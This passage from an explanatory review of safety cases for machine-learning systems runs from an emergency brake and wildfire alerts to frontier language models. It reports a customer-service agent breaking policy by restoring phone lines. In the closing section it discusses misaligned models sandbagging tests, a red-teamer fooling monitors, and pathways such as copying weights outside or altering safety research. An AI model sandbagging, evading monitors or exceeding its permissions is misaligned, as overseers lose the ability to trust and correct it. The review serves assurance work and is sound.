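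0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)² ≈ 0.053

The second test reduces the risk from 10% to 5.3%, though the team might have expected 1%. A third test with the same data would reduce it only to about 5.0%, and more such tests could never bring it below 5%. Correcting the labels would reduce the risk far more. For the stop signs, a third test could be a drive on a closed track, where engineers can measure the position of each sign themselves.

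### Putting a number on confidence

The same problem arises when a team tries to calculate its confidence in a whole argument. Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. The chance that all ten are true depends on how the doubts are related. It is about 60% (0.95¹⁰) if the doubts are independent, 95% if they all come from one shared cause, and 50% if no two of the claims can be false at the same time.

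*Certus* (2025) introduces a language for making such calculations explicit. It represents confidence as a fuzzy set, so a reviewer's confidence can be partly "high" and partly "medium" instead of an exact percentage. A defeater lowers confidence in the claim it challenges, and can itself be more or less credible. Before calculating anything, the software checks the team's formulas against 12 rules for handling defeaters. This can catch a formula that gives the wrong weight to a doubt, but it can't detect poor judgements by the reviewer.

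Critics worry that numbers make those judgements look more rigorous than they are. Gohar and colleagues cite Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway's warning that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour. In the ten-claim example, a team that wants a high number can assume one shared cause and report 95%.

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess confidence from four perspectives, including logical soundness and probability. In earlier templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield and colleagues called the "calculus of confidence" a research topic and expected that in many situations a team would simply judge whether it had dealt with its defeaters well enough.

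Numbers are most trustworthy when they are derived from measurements, as a confidence bound on a failure rate is. A number for the soundness of an inference is someone's opinion, but it can still help set priorities. If a reviewer is 60% confident in one claim and 99% confident in each of the other nine, the team can see where to work first without agreeing on a figure for overall confidence.

### What 456 recorded runs showed

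A team can also record what the evidence shows about each requirement instead of giving a single confidence score. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) does this for an AI agent that handles customer service for a phone company. It uses 456 recorded runs from a public benchmark, four for each of 114 tasks. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current agents.

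The benchmark's own check failed 231 runs. Huang then added three more methods:

| Method | What it looks for | Runs flagged | Flagged so far by any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's check | A missing or wrong outcome | 231 | 231 |
| Rule checker | Breaches of 19 rules from the company's policy and procedures | 338 | 391 |
| Support checker | Certain actions and statements that the agent had no grounds for | 117 | 401 |
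| Monitor | Signs that the run will fail the benchmark's check | 183 | 407 |

In one run, the agent read that a customer's contract had ended but restored the phone line anyway, which the policy forbids. The benchmark counted this run as a success because it required only that the agent hand the customer over to a person. The rule checker found 30 runs with forbidden restorations, 22 of which the benchmark had passed.

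In another run, the agent told a customer that there was plenty of data left and then charged $2 for more. It broke none of the rules, and it had checked the customer's data usage before adding data, as one rule required. The support checker flagged the purchase because it contradicted what the agent had just read.

The total of 407 slightly overstates the failures. Only the monitor flagged six of those runs. It had learned to predict which runs would fail the benchmark's check, and all six passed, so they are false alarms by its own standard. The other methods identified a specific problem in the remaining 401 runs, though some of these problems were minor, such as skipping a diagnostic step. The 49 unflagged runs may not be compliant, because each method detects only certain kinds of failure.

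Huang's results also include a case of dependent evidence. The monitor and the benchmark both flagged 161 runs, when about 93 would be expected if their verdicts were unrelated. Huang counts the two as one source of evidence because the monitor had learned from the benchmark's verdicts. The monitor caught none of the 30 forbidden restorations. Huang also compared two separately written versions of the rule checker, which agreed on all 9,120 verdicts. Since both used the same interpretation of the rules, their agreement is evidence that the code is correct, but not that the interpretation is.

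### A ledger of what remains unproved

Huang records the results in a ledger. Each entry, called an obligation, combines a requirement with the system it applies to and the standard of evidence it must meet. An obligation has one of three statuses:

| Status | Meaning | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | The evidence meets the standard | Seven of the 20 rules, which the agent never broke in the recorded runs | Nothing more, for this standard |
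| Addressed but not established | A method can check the requirement, but the evidence falls short | The other 13 rules, each of which the agent broke at least once | A better agent or stronger evidence |
| Unaddressed | No method in use can check the requirement | The agent never restores a line whose contract has really ended, even if the company's records are wrong | A new method |

The ledger separates obligations with weak evidence from obligations that haven't been addressed. More runs of the same benchmark might strengthen weak evidence, but they can't settle an unaddressed obligation.

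A rule counts as "established" if it applied in at least one run and was never broken, so the label means less than it might seem to. The rule against making more than one call in a message applied in all 456 runs, and the agent never broke it. Because the four attempts at each task are related, Huang treats the 456 runs as 114 independent trials, which gives an upper bound of 2.6% on the rate of breaches. Counting every run separately would have given 0.66%. Even the 2.6% bound applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark.

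To stop the forbidden restorations, Huang adds a gate, a program that blocks prohibited actions before they happen. When Huang replayed the recordings, the gate rejected all 30 forbidden restorations. This establishes that an agent with the gate complies with the ban, provided that every restoration request goes through the gate and the gate can still read the contract record. The agent without the gate still does not comply.

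The other results don't carry over to the agent with the gate, because nobody has recorded what that agent does after a refusal. It might apologise, or it might look for another way to restore the line. In an ordinary assurance case, a team could easily combine the gate's guarantee with test results from the agent without the gate. The ledger guards against this by treating the agent with the gate and the agent without it as two systems.

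The ledger can't include a requirement that nobody has thought of. Huang's 20 rules are one interpretation of one company's policy, so a reviewer still has to ask which rules are missing.

### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing takes so much work that researchers have tried to automate parts of it. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested whether language models could find defeaters in two case studies. A model can quickly produce hundreds of doubts, but someone has to decide which are worth investigating.

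People often disagree about this. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed 171 AI-generated defeaters for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two experts had scored how well each defeater explained what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. The researchers measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa:

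κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of defeaters on which the experts agreed, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters (56%) on why the cruise-control flaws mattered, and chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to predict the scores, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.84 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But they trained it on defeaters that the two experts had agreed about, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would handle disputed ones, where a team most needs help. The scores also measure how specific and reasonable a defeater sounds, not whether it is true, so a well-written objection to good brakes could score higher than a vague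 objection to faulty ones.

Yu and colleagues asked four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to review four whole assurance cases, including one for a pump that delivers painkillers. Each model carried out the GSN standard's four review steps on each case, using three styles of prompt. The researchers repeated every combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

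In the study, one researcher scored every review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5. The study doesn't give an error rate because the researchers had no agreed list of the faults in each case. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and a sample review, compared with 2.92 with a plain prompt. Even with the better prompt, it averaged only 3 for usefulness at criticising the argument.

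Some of the mistakes were basic. In the pump's assurance case, two goals had the same label, G3. The goal about overdosing had no evidence under it, but the goal about underdosing did. Gemini reported that both lacked evidence. The models consistently found at least half of the duplicate labels, but they sometimes missed the rest and overlooked some unsupported claims. They also wrongly flagged problems with supporting documents that the researchers hadn't given them.

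The models also rated each case from 1 (no faults) to 5. Their agreement was close to chance, with a version of kappa for several raters between −0.16 and 0.15. But this version treats ratings of 2 and 3 as being as different as 1 and 5, and the models' average ratings were all between 2.5 and 3.75, so they may have disagreed less than the kappa values suggest.

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. To find out, researchers could plant known faults in sound assurance cases, then count how many each model finds and how many false alarms it raises. The faults should include bad inferences as well as duplicate labels, because a reviewer that finds every duplicate label could still wrongly accept a perfect average precision as proof that a car can accurately estimate its distance from a stop sign.

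## Uses in vehicles, medicine, wildfire detection and government

Several teams have published safety cases, or large parts of them, for working machine-learning systems. These are more informative than invented examples like the stop-sign detector because they include real measurements, some of them unfavorable to the system.

### An emergency brake in a simulated car

SMIRK is an automatic brake that stops a simulated Audi A4 when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a group of Swedish researchers and companies built SMIRK and applied all six stages of AMLAS to it. The group published the complete safety case, the software and 185 GB of images.

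When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects the detection if it differs too much. Rules then remove physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes at full power.

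The team identified two hazards: the car may fail to detect a pedestrian, or it may brake hard when nobody is there, which the team calls ghost braking. Failing to detect a pedestrian is more likely to kill someone, but the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do nothing to counteract ghost braking.

To keep the work manageable, the team chose a very small operating domain: a country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. It set six performance requirements. The detector easily met those for position (within 50 cm) and speed (10 images a second). On the verification data, the other four came out like this:

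| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but by the limits in the table it fails the last one. They required 99% of sequences to have no more than one miss in five frames, so at most 1% can fail. With the complete system 2.3% failed, but they compared the results with a limit of 3% when they reported them.

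The anomaly detector causes this failure. Without it, SMIRK has twice the permitted rate of false detections, so the team needs it to prevent ghost braking. Within 80 metres it removed 307 of 330 false detections, but it also rejected 2,762 images of pedestrians that the first detector had found. All of those pedestrians were within 50 metres of the car.

The verification images show only three figures from the simulator's catalogue: a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker. Most of the misses involved the worker. The anomaly detector raised the number of misses from 74 to 87 for the businesswoman and from 54 to 2,600 for the worker, probably because none of the three figures in its training data dressed like a construction worker. SMIRK still found the worker in about 96% of his images, so checking only the overall limits does not reveal the problem. The team's log of known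 errors lists children, partly hidden people and the anomaly detector's weakness at close range, but not the worker.

SMIRK is required to work "irrespective of" a pedestrian's appearance. The verification set has 208,884 images, but it amounts to only three trials of that requirement, and one went noticeably worse than the other two.

The team also tested the whole car in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with objects such as cones and cubes. It never braked for an object, and it braked for all 25 pedestrians but still hit two. In one collision, the car was travelling at 11 metres a second when the pedestrian appeared 15 metres ahead, and braking cut the impact speed to about 3 metres a second.

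The other collision is harder to explain. The car was travelling at 16 metres a second, and the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards it. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 8 metres a second every second. If the car had braked at once, it would have been travelling at less than 4 metres a second at impact, but its recorded impact speed was 15.99. The paper reports no delay in braking, but it measures delay from the moment the radar raises the alarm, so that figure would not reveal a late alarm. A reviewer should ask for the timeline of this test.

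Borg and colleagues say nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulator contains only the roadside objects that someone adds, so the detector has had little training in ignoring bins, bushes and signposts. Every simulated pedestrian also has the same radar signature.

The project's partner companies were also very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. To keep the project going, the team removed most of the record of which partner had contributed what, and it accepts that this weakens the study. Commercial safety cases would face the same problem, because an evidence trail is supposed to show who vouches for each result, and the people best placed to do so may have legal reasons to refuse.

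### Fire alerts from orbit

Most satellites that look for wildfires send their images to the ground for analysis. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that would detect fires by analysing images on board the satellite. A full image is 20.4 MB and a text alert is 5 kB, so a satellite could send 30 alerts in about an eighth of a second, while 30 images would take eight minutes. The design has eight small satellites, and the safety case covers their use over Oregon.

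The hazards are that firefighters miss a real fire or go to a false one while a real one burns elsewhere. The team set four requirements for the service:

- It must locate a fire to within 200 metres.
- It must report a fire within three hours of its start.
- It must identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures.
- It must raise no more than 52 false alarms a month.

The second depends mostly on how often a satellite passes and how quickly it can send a message, so the team assigned only the other three to the model.

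The limit of 52 false alarms a month was meant to keep the new system from being worse than FIRMS, NASA's existing fire alert service. But 52 is the FIRMS monthly average for the whole United States, among about 5,000 detections, and Oregon covers less than 3% of the country. A system that raised 52 false alarms a month in Oregon alone would meet the requirement and could still be far worse than FIRMS. Limiting the share of alerts that are false to about 1% would have made the comparison fair.

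Verification revealed a serious fault. People from another organisation collected images from five kinds of landscape, and the developers didn't know which ones contained fires. The model failed on every urban image, all from Greater Tokyo, because it reported many fires that weren't there. It failed on only one other image, where it put the fire in the wrong place, and the team doesn't yet know why.

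The urban failure may have come from the labels. The team knew that the automatic labels in its main data set might mark intense heat in cities as fire. A model trained on those labels could learn the same mistake, and a test that used them would count it as correct. The developers' own test on 1,000 image tiles from that data set found no false alarms. The fault appeared only on images from outside that data set, which is a good argument for independent verification data.

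Hawkins and colleagues respond by recording that the model is unsuitable for urban areas. This makes the claim more accurate, but the satellites will still fly over cities such as Portland. The system therefore has to discard alerts from cities, and the team needs evidence that it doesn't also discard real fires at their edges.

The last test ran the model on flight-type hardware in a simulation, using real images of Oregon. The team had planned to compare the alerts with those from FIRMS, but the two sets of images were taken at different times. People therefore inspected the images by eye, using three standards of strictness for doubtful cases. Among 921 detections, they counted:

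| Standard | Missed fires | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The model missed fewer than 1% of fires by any of the three standards, so it met the 95% requirement as far as the inspectors could tell. The false alarms are a bigger problem than the paper suggests. Hawkins and colleagues write that the model "marginally missed" the limit by the critical standard and met it by the other two, but the 96 false alarms by the critical standard are nearly twice the limit of 52. That limit is also for a month, while the paper describes the 921 detections as coming from one satellite pass. If that is right, even the moderate standard would reach the monthly limit within two passes. The results would support a claim about false alarms only if the team combined them with the number of passes and fires in a typical month.

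The system hadn't flown when the paper came out. The University of York's project web page, *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)*, lists the result as a demonstration system tested in a mission simulator.

### Drug doses without an agreed right answer

Doctors often disagree about how to treat sepsis. The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns which actions tend to earn a reward, in this case the patient's survival 90 days after admission to intensive care. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the developers trained it on the records of 17,083 patients. Every four hours, it sorts each patient into one of 750 states and suggests doses for that state.

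Since nobody could specify the correct dose, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, specified doses that were almost certainly wrong. Clinicians helped them define four situations in which a patient gets far too much or too little of a treatment. They then checked how often doctors had made these decisions in past records:

| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition arose | Doctors' unsafe decisions |
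|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | The maximum dose of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure but signs of too much fluid | The maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Writing requirements this way is useful when experts can't agree on the best action but can agree that some actions are terrible. However, a model could avoid all four situations and still give poor treatment.

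The high percentages for doctors may overstate how often their decisions were unsafe. Some patients with low blood pressure were otherwise fairly well, and a doctor may have chosen to wait. Others were dying, and doctors may have stopped active treatment. Patients with certain kinds of brain haemorrhage may need unusually high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been limited, but they accept that some remained and that doctors probably had good reasons for some of the "unsafe" decisions.

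The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe recommendations than the doctors in three of the four situations. In the third, which was rare, the difference wasn't statistically significant. The significance test treated every decision as independent, although many came from the same patient, so the evidence is weaker than the test implies.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, a figure they found by trial and error. Across 984,269 decision points, the doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions (2.2%). The original model recommended 20,079, and the retrained one recommended 18,929 (1.9%).

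That is 12% fewer than the doctors, but a modest result for a model trained specifically to avoid these decisions. A penalty discourages an action but does not forbid it. Because each unsafe situation has an exact definition, a separate program could check every recommendation and refer any that match to a doctor, much as Huang's gate blocked forbidden phone-line restorations. The researchers also counted the retrained model's unsafe recommendations on its own training data, so the improvement may be smaller for new patients.

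There is no evidence yet that the safer version helps patients. Festor and colleagues did not assess outcomes, because it is hard to tell from old records what would have happened if doctors had followed a different policy. They also left out two parts of AMLAS, data management and testing in the field. They describe the original AI Clinician as a proof of concept, not meant for real use as it stood.

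### Scoring bids for government contracts

Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, study the same problem in tender evaluation, where the main danger of replacing a human reviewer with a model is that a government awards a contract unfairly or spends public money badly, rather than physical harm. Because bids have no correct score, the safety case compares the new review process with the old one, although the researchers note that the processes used as baselines often have no formal certification.

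The arithmetic from the garden's blur test shows how much data such a comparison could take. Suppose two human reviewers disagree seriously on 20 of 100 bids, and a human and the model disagree seriously on 22 of another 100. The measured increase is two percentage points, but the 95% upper bound on the increase is almost 12. To show that the increase is below five points, the agency would need about 1,000 bids in each group if the rates stayed the same. If both pairs scored the same bids, the agency would need fewer, and the comparison would be fairer because some tenders are harder to judge than others.

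An agency that buys something specialised once a year may not have 1,000 comparable bids. To reach that number, it would have to combine different kinds of tender, which assumes that a model good at comparing cleaning contracts is also good at comparing software. It could instead keep both human reviewers and use the model as a third opinion while it collects data.

Lee and colleagues also propose that outsiders review the evidence. Developers would build the safety case with one tool, a government body or accredited third party would check the evidence with another, and a shared registry would store the approved versions. An oversight body could then compare systems and trace changes between versions. Outside review would address a weakness of safety cases written and judged by a system's supporters, if the reviewers had the time and authority to reject a safety case.

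### A driving model that takes instructions

SMIRK's detector performs one task, and engineers can test the radar, rules and brakes around it separately. A vision-language-action model combines those functions. It takes camera images and a passenger's instructions in ordinary language, and produces both driving actions and a spoken or written explanation. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) develops argument patterns for such systems and tries them on SimLingo, which drives in the CARLA simulator using only a camera.

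A passenger may ask for something dangerous, which is a new hazard. "Reverse" is a reasonable instruction in an empty car park, but following it could kill a child behind the car. Because the safety of an instruction depends on what the camera shows, a team can't test the language and the vision separately.

Yu and colleagues start with an ordinary hazard analysis, identifying what could go wrong in each of nine driving situations, including crossing a junction, changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They then extend the analysis to "safe events", in which the car should follow instructions. From this they develop one argument pattern for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones.

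A safety case needs both patterns. A car that never responded to instructions would satisfy the first, but it would also fail to respond if a passenger saw a cyclist that the camera had missed and shouted "stop".

Even with the patterns, the team must decide how often the car must be right. If one instruction in 1,000 is dangerous, and the car rejects 99% of dangerous instructions and 1% of safe ones, then about 91% of its refusals are mistakes. Out of 100,000 instructions, it rejects 99 dangerous ones and 999 safe ones. Passengers would soon learn to argue with it. If each new wording of a dangerous instruction has an independent 1% chance of success, a passenger who tries five wordings has about a 5% chance of getting the car to obey. A realistic test would therefore include repeated, reworded requests as well as single ones.

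SimLingo is supposed to comment on the driving situation. A passenger who hears "slowing for a pedestrian" will assume that the car has seen the pedestrian and is slowing down, but a fluent explanation could accompany the wrong manoeuvre. A team would therefore have to test the commentary separately, checking it against both the scene and the car's actions.

The procedure for building the case is less convincing than the hazard analysis. It consists of searching the system's documents for suitable evidence for each goal at the bottom of the argument, then attaching that evidence to the goal. The written steps don't cover goals that lack good evidence, although Yu and colleagues intend the goals to reveal such gaps. An analyst in a hurry could attach the closest available test result, so each link needs a search for defeaters (reasons the evidence might not support the goal).

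The claim in SimLingo's case that the system is sufficiently safe applies only to the simulator. The researchers leave several topics to future work: ambiguous instructions, deliberately misleading instructions, conflicts between words and images, and trials on other driving systems. These include some of the hardest problems with a model that accepts open-ended language, so the patterns are best read as an outline of what a full case would need.

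### How the approach entered official guidance

Official bodies have begun to recommend parts of this approach, but most of the documents are advice. Paterson and colleagues list three that AMLAS has supported: supplementary guidance from England's health service on using AMLAS in health care, an introductory guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles. The first two explain how to do the work but don't require it. ISO published the third in 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full international standard. Like other ISO documents, it binds a company only if a law, regulator or contract requires it.

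Hawkins and colleagues note that standards in several fields already require a safety case for software, citing the UK's defence safety standard and the car-safety standard ISO 26262. The editions they cite date from 2017 and 2018, before AMLAS existed, so a supplier required to follow one of them must produce a safety case but can use a method other than AMLAS for the learned component.

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a process for the US Department of Defense, where most of them work. The process's top claim is broader than safety, requiring the system to achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope without introducing unacceptable risks at any point in its life.

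The process has three phases. First, the programme describes the system and its mission, defines the claims, decides what evidence each one needs, and plans how to keep the assurance valid after deployment. Second, it tests and improves the system repeatedly until the people responsible accept the top claim. Third, it monitors the system in use and reassesses it at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear.

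The main benefit of this process would be bringing together specialists who now work separately. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes a conventional security test and a mechanical safety review, but neither the security testers nor the safety reviewers check whether an enemy could use a specially printed patch to fool the robot's vision and make it move dangerously. A single assurance argument covering the whole robot would give someone a reason to check for that attack.

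The framework doesn't set limits for performance or risk, or prescribe test methods. This lets it cover both logistics software and unmanned vehicles, but a weak programme could choose weak limits and still follow every step correctly. Kapusta and colleagues write that the process needs more detail before people can use it in practice. The framework is a proposal meant to work alongside the department's existing procedures. The department's 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems is also guidance, but military programmes have to follow its directive on autonomy in weapons.

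### Who did the work, and whether it helped

The published cases differ in who made the argument and how close the system came to real use:

| System | Who made the argument | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | The team that built it | A simulator |
| Wildfire alert | Researchers who developed AMLAS, with a satellite company | Satellite images and a mission simulator |
| AI Clinician | Its developers, with researchers who developed AMLAS | Past hospital records |
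| Tender evaluation | Researchers, most of them from CSIRO | A case study in government |
| SimLingo | Researchers who had not built it | A driving simulator |

SMIRK is the best test of whether outsiders can use AMLAS, because none of AMLAS's inventors worked on the project, though they did give the team a workshop. The team completed all six stages, but it had to produce the 34 documents, data sets and other items that AMLAS requires, even for an empty road with one pedestrian.

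Independent checking was limited. Another organisation collected the verification images for the wildfire model, but that is different from reviewing the argument. SMIRK's team held two formal inspections of its requirements, with reviewers from the organisations in the project. It also counts the journal's peer review as a review of the safety case, but journal referees decide whether research deserves publication and aren't responsible for a vehicle's safety on the road. None of the papers on SMIRK, the wildfire system, the AI Clinician or SimLingo reports that a regulator or independent safety assessor accepted the case.

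Publication lets outsiders do some of this checking. Anyone can compare SMIRK's written limit of 1% with the 3% used in its results, or notice that the anomaly detector mostly rejects one construction worker. A manufacturer's safety case is usually confidential, so a similar mistake might stay hidden unless a regulator or an internal reviewer found it.

The cases also provide some evidence that the process finds faults. Testing against a written limit showed that SMIRK's detector raised too many false alarms without the anomaly detector, and testing on independent images showed that the wildfire model failed in cities. A good test team might have found both faults without a safety case, and none of the studies included a comparison with a team that worked without one.

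No one yet knows whether safety cases for learned components prevent accidents. The braking system has never been used on a road, and the published evidence for the wildfire system and the AI Clinician predates any real use. Paterson and colleagues mention that AMLAS has been applied to a prostate cancer diagnosis system that has reached clinical use, but they report no comparison of patients' outcomes. They are evaluating AMLAS further through case studies, which should show whether engineers find it practical and whether it produces clear arguments. To find out whether it also reduces harm, researchers would have to compare failures after release in similar systems developed with and without a safety case.

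## Safety cases for the most capable AI models

SMIRK had one job on one kind of road, so its builders could describe in advance how a safe brake would behave. A single general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, may write software, answer medical questions or work for hours as an agent, taking actions on a computer with little supervision. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case applies to a given context. However, a company that sells access to a general-purpose model doesn't know most of the contexts in which people will use it.

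Developers also discover much of what such a model can do only after training it. The team behind a stop-sign detector can list its hazards before collecting any images, because the detector does only one task. The developers of a new language model may expect it to program better than the last one, but they can't predict which computer systems it will be able to break into. They therefore finish the list of hazards only when the company has already paid for the model and wants to use it.

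Tests can refute the most important requirements much more easily than they can confirm them. One conversation can show that a model violates a requirement to give "no serious help to an attacker", but no number of refusals can show that it meets the requirement. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* gives the example of a charity's AI agent that must not reveal donors' details, and doesn't reveal any in 10,000 tests. It takes more evidence than this to show that the agent won't leak details in use, and still more to show that it can't. Even if the tests were a fair sample of ordinary use, the zero-failure rule would only rule out leak rates above 0.03%, or 300 leaks in a million conversations. The tests are not a fair sample of attacks, because attackers keep changing their wording until something works.

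### Three ways to argue that a model is safe enough

Two papers from 2024 helped bring safety cases to "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that the systems don't pose an unacceptable risk. Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for one such explanation, about cyberattacks. A developer using it identifies ways attackers might use the model, turns them into tasks for the model to attempt, and argues from the results that the model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk.

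CSIRO's taxonomy has six types of argument, but the debate about frontier models mostly concerns three: that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm (an inability argument), that safeguards would prevent that harm, and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Inability arguments work well for weak models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. One of the main reasons was that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with this claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

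Within months, the argument was harder to support. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the work of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. The model was scoring so highly on most autonomy tests that they no longer showed the limits of its abilities, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The staff know the work well, but their opinions are much weaker evidence than a test the model fails.

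An inability argument also holds only if the model performs as well as it can on tests. A misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, might deliberately do badly. Anthropic argued in 2025 that this would rarely help such a model, because people give an unreliable model less access and fewer chances to do harm. METR disagreed, arguing that a model might gain by hiding its abilities until a better opportunity came.

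Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer must argue that its safeguards are sufficient. The best evidence comes from people who try to defeat them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still concluded that this would be very hard for current models, because monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. The safeguards therefore depend partly on the model's inability to plan an attack without leaving readable signs of it.

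The third argument is that harm is possible but the risk is small enough. This is often the most realistic claim, but there are no accident statistics for AI systems escaping human control, so the estimate depends heavily on judgement. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) cited weeks of uneventful public use of Opus 4.6 as one reason for confidence. Uneventful use is better evidence about common failures than about rare, catastrophic ones, as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying showed.

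Developers often state the result as a rating such as "low", which is hard to test. In 2025, METR suggested that Anthropic specify which evidence would change its conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. A list like that would let reviewers check the rating even without a numerical limit.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

A model can do harm before release because an agent may practise its tasks on real computers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard when each new level of capability brings new complexity.

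*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), describes the review procedure. Once the safety case is written, another staff member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it and assesses the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. A second press account, IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), also describes these individual vetoes.

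According to Bu, a new finding that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, should immediately trigger a plan to pause all affected runs. Together with the dissenting report, this would address two of the Nimrod's problems. Someone would have the job of finding defeaters, and work couldn't continue while a serious doubt was unresolved.

However, the people with vetoes all work for the company, and some of them are responsible for producing better models. OpenAI proposes to hold the leaders of a training run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to be careful, but they also have strong reasons to finish the run. In Bu's account, internal oversight bodies can read the safety case and auditors have enough access to check it, but the senior leaders hold the veto.

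OpenAI is still putting the guidelines into practice and expects to revise them. According to IT之家, the company paused training of its newest model around the same time, after a growing number of reports that AI agents had gained access to sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly. The pause is evidence that OpenAI will interrupt a training run, but not that a written safety case would have led it to do so.

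### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed arguments of this kind. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. One part considers whether a misaligned model could use its access inside an organisation to help cause a catastrophe, for example by altering the results of safety research or copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic describes eight such pathways, makes eight supporting claims, and rates the overall risk as low, up from very low in its previous rating.

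Much of the argument depends on the first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities that would let them deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight methods. Several later claims rely on Anthropic not having seen signs of severe misalignment, which is reassuring only if Anthropic would have seen such signs in a severely misaligned model.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that a model is severely misaligned, and let d be the probability that the developer would notice if it were. If the developer finds no signs, and a well-behaved model never produces false ones, then:

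P(misaligned | no signs) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular problem. If the developer would notice the problem nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the probability to 1.1%. If the developer would notice it only three times out of ten, the probability is still 7.2%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a reviewer has to examine the detection methods as closely as the results.

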